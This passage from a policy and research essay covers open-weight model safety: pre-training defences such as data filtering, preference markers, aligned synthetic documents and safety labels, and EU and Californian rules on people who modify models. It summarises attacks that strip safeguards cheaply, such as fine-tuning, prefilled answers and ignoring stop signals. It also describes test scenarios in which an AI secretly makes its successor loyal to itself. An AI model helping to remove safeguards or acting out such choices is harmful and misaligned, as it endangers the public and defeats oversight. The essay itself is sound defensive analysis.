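The price of making an unsafe model hardly matters to people who only want to download one, because they just need someone else to have paid it. For a popular open model, someone nearly always will have, whether the price was $450 or $5. A lower price mainly helps people who want an unsafe version that doesn't exist yet, such as one that specialises in an unusual task.

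Each group that adapts a model has to pay for alignment training to keep its own version safe. Keeping 1,000 adapted versions safe would cost $450,000 at $450 each, but $5,000 at $5 each. Cheap alignment training could therefore help people who maintain safe versions more than people who copy unsafe ones. It helps only if the groups know that they need to do the training and test the result, and it has no effect on people who don't want a safe model.

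Even if the groups share their safety examples, each group still has to check its own version of the model, while someone who downloads an unsafe model only needs it to comply with requests.

Unsafe copies go out of date when a developer releases a stronger model. Somebody then has to alter the new model too, which gives the developer a chance to make alteration harder. That chance is brief with current open models, because altering them can take minutes.

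The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove models after release, which makes copies harder to find and significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions. Removal would do less to stop someone who already has a copy or knows where else to look. The developer who spoke to NPR is already working to keep his software available in case the platforms start removing altered models.

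## Building safety in during pre-training

Further training easily weakens alignment that a model learns in a short stage at the end of training. Some researchers therefore try to make the model safer earlier, while it is still learning to predict text. They have tried labelling the training text, removing dangerous material from it, and adding descriptions of good behaviour. Changes made during pre-training might be harder to undo, because few people can afford to repeat it.

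### Scoring text by preference

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training models with only 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Software scored each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. The models still learned from insults and other unwanted text, but learned to associate them with the bad marker. When the researchers used the models, they started the text with the good marker.

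For offensive language, the method reduced the average probability that a classifier judged the model's text toxic from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced the model's ability more than this method did.

Korbak and colleagues also gave some models ordinary pre-training first and introduced the markers only for the last half or last tenth of the text. Models trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 on a test of how much personal information they revealed (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for those given markers in the last half and 0.0023 for those given them in the last tenth. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, because the model with markers throughout saw up to ten times as much scored text. The researchers used the same software to score the training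 text and to judge the results, so the models may have learned to avoid only what that software detects.

Korbak and colleagues say that scoring takes little compute compared with pre-training, which is true when the classifier is much smaller than the model. In their own experiment on offensive language, the two were the same size. Scoring therefore took about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, and added a third to the 6N needed for training. The same classifier would add only about 0.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a developer can reuse the scores in later runs.

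They later fine-tuned the models on standard language tasks but reported only task performance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in behaviour remained.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing text about a dangerous subject from the training data should stop a model from learning much about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with fairly harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods.

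The researchers had a language model list keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. They treated any training document with at least two of the keywords as suspect. The stricter filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.4 per cent of the main pre-training set. A less strict filter, which they used only for the last 50 billion tokens, passed suspect documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

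The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general ability did not suffer. They knew a little more in a multiple-choice format, where models can often guess. (On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent.)

Filtering took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the FLOP used in training, but its share of GPU-hours was probably much larger. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost $5,760 at $2 an hour. Training a very similar model from start to finish takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, so filtering would add about 14 per cent. The chips must have been idle or working slowly for most of the run, possibly because the keyword search ran on ordinary processors. A developer would need to filter each dataset only once.

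The effect of filtering was unusually durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers also found that training on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, but did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

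Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data is the real obstacle, because the dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. If the useful text is already in published papers, collecting it could be much cheaper.

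An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary first. A model with a web search tool could find such summaries itself. The researchers reply that people can also search the web, so the model adds little when the information is easy to find. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model can explain a difficult paper to someone who would not understand it alone.

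Circuit breaking helped here, since models with both defences resisted answering even when the summary was in the prompt. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a closed model, the ability to use supplied knowledge could be an advantage, because the provider could give approved researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and keep it from everyone else.

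The team also tried training the model on documents about the subject that another model had rewritten to include false information. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the model's test scores. They suspect that even incorrect biology helped the model guess the answers.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for shaping behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic or harmful text and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical fact comes from a few documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. A developer who wants a model to be honest or to accept being shut down therefore needs a method other than filtering by subject.

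### Adding examples of good conduct

Pre-training data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave badly, and whether text about well-behaved AI has the opposite effect.

The researchers compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3 per cent of the web documents and 7.9 per cent of the mid-training documents with other text. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one model's synthetic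 documents, AI systems in difficult situations took the misaligned action, and in the other's they took the aligned one.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering the model two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between making it loyal to the developer's goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to check whether the effect extended to situations the documents had not covered.

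All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions and the average score on seven tests of general ability after post-training. The last two rows are for models trained on the aligned examples only at a late stage.

| Pre-training text | Misaligned before post-training | Misaligned after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 49% |
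| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% | 48% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 46% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 45% |
| Aligned examples in mid-training only | 6% | 24% | 47% |
| Aligned examples in a short extra stage | 1% | 15% | 47% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Misaligned choices also fell on the separate questions, from 40 to 6 per cent before post-training. After post-training, the model with aligned examples throughout still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, with rates of 9 and 34 per cent when the researchers instructed both to be helpful, honest and harmless.

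The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pre-training behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. Post-training also made the models trained on examples of aligned AI slightly or considerably worse. The researchers attribute this to the safety data, which mostly covered misuse and toxic language, while their test covered deception and power-seeking.

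Training on stories about friendly AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, had less effect than training on documents about specific high-stakes choices. This may be because much of a story is plot and scenery, or because the more effective documents resembled the test.

Scores fell by two to four percentage points on average, which Tice and colleagues call minimal, but the losses were uneven. With aligned examples throughout, scores fell from 85 to 74 per cent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 per cent on everyday physical reasoning. Adding the examples later largely avoided the drop in science but lowered general knowledge scores from 53 to 47 per cent. The researchers trained each model only once because of the expense, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

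A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at their assumed price of $1.75 an hour. Training on the 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents took only about 140 of those hours. Generating the documents probably cost more. If 32-billion-parameter models had written them all, at 5 to 20 per cent of an H100's peak speed, generation would have cost roughly $900 to $3,400, not counting any reasoning that the models wrote first. Generating the documents and training on them would together have cost between 3 and 10 per cent of the $35,000.

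The short extra stage was far cheaper. It took 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, which would need about 26 GPU-hours at the speed the team reported. That would cost $45, plus perhaps $80 to $310 for writing the documents. The low cost makes the method much more practical, but it undermines the idea that the safety lasts because it was trained in during an expensive stage. Anyone with the base model could also afford to run the same short stage with misaligned examples, which raised misaligned choices from 45 to 73 per cent. They were still at 46 per cent after post-training.

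To see whether the effect survived further training, the researchers gave the finished models another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Each model stayed at about its previous level of misalignment. This is encouraging, but it was also true of the models trained without aligned examples, so the test doesn't show that pre-training made alignment more durable than post-training would have.

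In a harsher test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Training on narrow harmful data like this can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. All four of the main models showed it, and the aligned examples gave no consistent protection.

Ordinary post-training may also achieve similar scores. Olmo 3 7B, which was not trained on these synthetic documents, made misaligned choices 15 per cent of the time, close to the 13 per cent for the best-behaved model in the table. The model differs in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but its result suggests that the benefit could shrink when a developer already does thorough post-training.

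### Putting safety judgements into the text

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a classifier adds a short label to each passage of up to about 100 words, marking it as safe or unsafe. Labels for unsafe passages also give the type of harm and are followed by a signal to stop. The model learns to write these labels itself, so that it can interrupt an answer that has become harmful. During SFT, the researchers add the same labels to the example answers.

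The classifier has 600 million parameters. Running it over the training text adds about 12 per cent to the compute for the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the study, but would add less than 1 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The labels also lengthen the training text and the finished model's answers, so the model continues to cost the developer slightly more to run.

To test why safe data might not be enough, Li and colleagues built an artificial world whose documents describe imaginary drugs and their effects. A model may explain what a drug does, including its side effects, but must not say which drug would cause a given harm. They trained small models on different versions of the documents, then attacked the models by writing the start of their answers or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

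| Treatment of the text | Successful attacks, answer started | Successful attacks, after fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | not given |
| Forbidden statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Forbidden statements removed, labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

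The first model's training data never stated which drug to use to cause a harm, but the model could infer this from the permitted descriptions of side effects. Also removing those descriptions made the model safe but much less useful. With the labels, a few attacks still succeeded, but the model answered safe questions much more accurately.

Filtering in general has this problem, because a capable model may infer what the developer left out. Labels may not solve it for models that people can download. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the model only through the provider's service, but someone with the weights could change the software to ignore the signal to stop.

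### Passing the safety on to other models

If safety from pre-training could be copied, one developer could pay for it and others could add it to models they already have. Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) using distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. The teacher model was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model by Maini and colleagues, who had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages in safer form and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles before pre-training.

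The student model writes an answer, and the teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers also train the student on ordinary instructions so that it keeps its general ability. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers first match the stretches of text that the tokens cover.

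They compared the students with models of the same kind that had only ordinary safety post-training, then fine-tuned all of them on school mathematics. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across four tests. Ability is the average score on four other tests, measured before the mathematics training.

| Model | Harmful before | Harmful after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
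| SafeLM 1.7B, the source of the safety | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-training only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-training only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

SafeLM stayed safe but was a poor general model, scoring little better than chance on a broad knowledge test. The distilled students kept their ability, and showed about a third to two-thirds as much harm as post-training alone would have allowed. The transfer was weaker for the two Llama models, which come from a different family. The transfer also depended on the student writing the answers. When SmolLM2 learned from answers written by SafeLM instead, its harmful responses rose to 15.5 per cent after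 the mathematics training, slightly worse than with no distillation.

Distilling into the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes about 8.4N FLOP per token by the usual formulas, where N is the number of parameters in the student. That is close to the compute needed for DPO and less than most reinforcement learning needs. If 100 million tokens were enough, a count used here only for illustration, the run would take about 37 H100-hours at 5 per cent of peak speed and cost about $75. The method is clearly much cheaper than pre-training a model.

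The cheaper method loses some of the durability. Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data. When these made up 10 per cent of the data, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful answers 51 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the version with post-training alone. At 20 per cent or more, it had no clear advantage, while SafeLM remained much safer. The method may therefore help people who adapt a model for ordinary work, but it offers little protection against someone determined to make the model unsafe.

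The team also tried to pass on a lack of biology knowledge by using a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* to train another 7-billion-parameter model. After the mathematics training, the student's score on the biology questions rose by less than a point, compared with about eight points for a model treated with a standard method for removing knowledge. Training on mathematics is a weak test. Training on biology text would show whether the student had lost the knowledge or had only learned not to use it.

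### Correcting mistakes

A developer that makes a mistake in post-training can repeat the run for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Repeating pre-training costs $35,000 for a model like those of Tice and colleagues and about $2.1 million for the larger Olmo 3. Mistakes are likely because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. For example, a remark about war between intelligent species led the keyword filter for AI discussion to flag a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course.

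Filtering is hard to undo, which makes it worse when filters remove useful text by mistake. A vaccine laboratory that needs the missing biology would find it about as hard to teach to the model as an attacker would. O'Brien and colleagues expect that with better classifiers, filters will remove less of the useful text, but some knowledge is useful for both vaccine research and attacks, and no classifier can separate the two uses.

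Mistakes in teaching behaviour are easier to correct. Post-training cut misaligned choices from 51 to 27 per cent in the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI. A developer can add good examples late in training and try again without starting over. This flexibility also lets other people change the behaviour.

### Scale and access

None of the models pre-trained in these studies has more than 6.9 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues tested short choices between two actions, because their models could not carry out the long tasks in which deception or sabotage would matter most. Larger models might infer missing knowledge more easily, but Ji and colleagues found that they also return more strongly to what they learned in pre-training, which could make good early training last longer. Settling this would require training larger models, which is expensive.

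Only organisations that pre-train models can filter the data from the start. By August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection the filtering provides. Filtering also doesn't affect the capable unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. It can hinder an attacker only if the filtered model would otherwise have been more useful to them than those existing models.

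Everyone who adapts a filtered model gets the benefit of filtering without having to remember to repair the model afterwards. If 1,000 groups adapted one, the $5,760 filtering run would cost less than $6 per group, compared with the $450 each might spend on its own DPO run. The groups would also inherit the developer's choices about what the model should know, which would be much harder to reverse than a refusal taught in post-training.

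## How laws treat people who modify a model

AI laws put most of their duties on whoever develops a model and makes it available. These can include documenting the training, assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers also have to decide who owes those duties when someone else modifies the model. If every modification created a new model with a new developer, a student who spent $450 on a DPO run could face much the same paperwork as Meta. But a rule that modifications never do so would let a company retrain somebody else's model extensively without anyone being responsible for the result.

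Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on legal obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data into one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. A modifier can also calculate it before training starts, but can only test the model's behaviour afterwards. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and says it may change its approach.

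### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts these duties on the "provider", meaning whoever places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

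Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that further training by that provider never creates a new model, so it stays responsible for its own later versions.

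Modifiers often don't know how much compute training the original model took. If they can't find out or estimate it, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for any other. The 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold used to calculate the lower figure still applied in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

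A modifier who crosses the threshold usually takes on modest duties. They must document only the modification, and their copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the new data. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

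### An alignment run under the rule

Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Re-aligning it with 1 per cent of that compute, which is within the range that developers have reported for alignment training, would take 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The legal threshold is about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a modifier could do 33 such runs without reaching it. At the speed of Olmo's pre-training and $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost $15,600 and reaching the threshold would cost $520,000.

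The model's size makes no difference, because the training run and the threshold are both measured as shares of the same total. Even Olmo 3 Think's post-training, which used 9.2 per cent as many GPU-hours as its pre-training, would be well below the threshold.

The fallback figures can produce odd results. For a model that took just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, a modification using 1 per cent as much compute takes about 10<sup>23</sup>, three times the fallback for an ordinary model. The modifier would become a provider if they did not know the original compute, but not if they did. The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft was stricter. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives the draft's threshold as about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and the Olmo run above used almost four times that.

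The European Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that, under the final rule, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without much regulation. It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. Cursor may already have become one with Composer 1.5, if its claim about post-training compute is right, the base model came from another company, and Composer 1.5 counts as general-purpose.

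Using a third of the original compute is a reasonable sign that somebody has rebuilt a model, but a poor test of whether the model has become more dangerous, because some large changes in ability and nearly all changes in behaviour take less compute than that. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, it used at most 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about a sixtieth of the lower fallback threshold. The compute used to train R1 itself would not count towards the smaller model's total.

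### California and New York

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models would have become the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would not apply to anyone below these amounts, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for people who rent out very large computer clusters.

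That would have left even a well-funded modifier free of duties, including the one with a seven-figure budget whom Wallace and colleagues imagined.

Below the threshold, the original developer kept its responsibilities. Before releasing a covered model, it had to test the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". It also had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an earlier draft also counted dangerous capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning.

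Probably because of a drafting mistake, the final text defines a fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes every cheap fine-tune, including the $450 run. The duty to test for later modifications would still have covered such runs, but the duty to prevent harm from derivatives might not have.

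In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the Governor of California objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become just as dangerous. The same objection applies to a large model that has been cheaply modified.

California's next law on the subject, *SB 53*, is narrower. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish information about them and report serious incidents. The total includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. But the law appears to count someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. Someone who adds 10<sup>24</sup> operations to a 10<sup>26</sup> model would therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

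SB 53 requires less of the original developer than SB 1047 would have. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of their own model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how they decide what counts as substantial. These larger developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from deploying a model, and the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. In principle, their assessments should therefore cover what happens when someone removes the safeguards. These provisions do not forbid them to publish the weights, even if they find a serious risk.

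The table compares these lines. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour and the speed of Olmo's pre-training.

| Rule | Compute at which a modifier takes on duties | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, April 2025 | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | $4,100 |
| EU fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $46,000 |
| EU main rule, applied to Olmo 3 32B | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $520,000 |
| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $4.6 million |
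| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $41 million |
| SB 53 | more than 10<sup>26</sup> | $137 million |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2025 bill for New York's RAISE Act covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, though the final law may be worded differently. Under such a test, a developer could argue that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm. That argument gets weaker as safeguards become easier to remove, because a developer that publishes weights today can be nearly certain that someone will alter them.

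### Duties on the original developer before release

A compute threshold low enough to cover a $450 run would also cover thousands of people who mean no harm, so most of the alternatives don't use compute to decide which modifiers to regulate. One alternative is to require the original developer to test, before release, what its model can do without safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A single thorough test then covers everyone who later modifies the model cheaply, and the developer can still decide not to release the model. The Commission's reasoning fits this approach. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk, which seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

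Developers of open models can object that this makes them responsible for the actions of strangers they can't monitor or stop. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse and withdraw access, so it can meet a duty of reasonable care much more easily. During the debate over SB 1047, the critic Dean Ball claimed that an early version would "outlaw open models". *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* replied that the bill would not cover most future open models and would place no duties on people who built on someone else's model. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, supporters added that a developer could publish even a covered model after suitable safety tests.

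These replies are convincing for small developers. Olmo 3's larger model took about a ninetieth of the compute that SB 1047 required for a model to be covered. The replies are less convincing for the most capable open models. If a model could help to cause mass casualties once its refusals were gone, and anyone could remove them in minutes, a developer who tested it honestly might find no acceptable way to publish the weights, and the duty would amount to a ban on publishing them. A ban may be the right outcome, but supporters of such a law should admit that it could lead to one.

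European providers also have trouble finding out what others have done with their models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, and recommends contracts that require them to report changes promptly and allow audits. Such contracts work better with business customers than with anonymous downloaders. They could also disqualify a developer from the Act's exemptions for open-source models, because the Commission expects a qualifying licence to let anyone alter the model freely, though it accepts proportionate terms against uses that would seriously endanger the public.

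### Rules based on changed behaviour

A law could instead apply based on what the modified model does. The European rule already does so in principle, since it uses compute only as an indicator of significant change. A regulator could add a safety test as another indicator, and even a run that used very little compute would then count as a significant change if it removed the model's refusals.

Harmless training can also fail a test that measures loss of safety, which is a problem for open-model developers and their users. A company that trained Llama 2 only to write better summaries could have become a regulated provider without knowing it. Someone who started from a base model that had never been trained to refuse could produce an equally unsafe assistant and pass the test, because there would be no loss of safety to measure. A fixed standard for the finished model would avoid that problem,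 but lawmakers would have to decide how often a tool for novelists or security researchers should refuse requests.

A compute threshold is also more predictable than a behaviour test. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the state must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both are harder with a behaviour test, which needs an agreed set of questions and an agreed judge.

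Rules about behaviour work better when they name a specific harm. From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown explains that the ban also covers offering a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. Someone who removes those measures from an image generator and offers it in the EU could therefore break the law, however little compute they used. The ban comes closer to directly prohibiting the removal of safeguards than anything in SB 53.

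The ban has limits, though. It covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't affect a language model that gives advice on weapons. It also applies to AI systems, and a court might have to decide whether a file of altered weights is one. Open-model developers also worry that a safeguard any user can delete might not count as a reasonable measure.

### Duties on hosting sites

Most people find altered models through a few large platforms, so intervening there would be efficient. Under the Commission's current guidelines, however, responsibility falls on whoever develops a model and uploads it to a repository, because that person, not the repository, counts as the provider.

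A legal duty to run basic safety checks on uploaded models would be affordable. Grading the answers for each check costs about $10, so checking 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face would cost around $60,000, plus the cost of generating the answers.

Deciding which altered models to remove would be much harder. Some have legitimate uses, and a platform that could be fined for leaving up a dangerous model but not for deleting a useful one would probably delete too many. Open-model developers could also object that a duty to remove models gives one or two companies control over what everyone else may share. Requiring platforms to remove a model only after a regulator has identified it as dangerous would reduce both problems, but removal would take longer.

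SB 1047 would have placed a duty on a different kind of intermediary, companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Someone who needed a few hundred GPU-hours to remove refusals would not have triggered the check.

### Penalties for harmful use

The remaining option is to leave modification unregulated and punish people who use a model to commit fraud, break into computers or build weapons. Criminal law already covers much of this. This option puts no burden on novelists, hospitals or language communities that want a model with different rules, so open-model developers have the least reason to oppose it. They could still object if prosecutors treated publishing a general-purpose model as assisting anyone who later misused it.

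Laws on modifying models are hard to enforce because the developer has no record of how people use an altered model, and the offender may be anonymous or abroad. Penalties are most likely to work against common crimes such as fraud, because the police can trace the money without knowing which model wrote the messages. They offer little protection against a mass-casualty attack, because the perpetrators may not care about punishment and no court can compensate the victims. For harms on that scale, the law has to apply before somebody publishes the weights.
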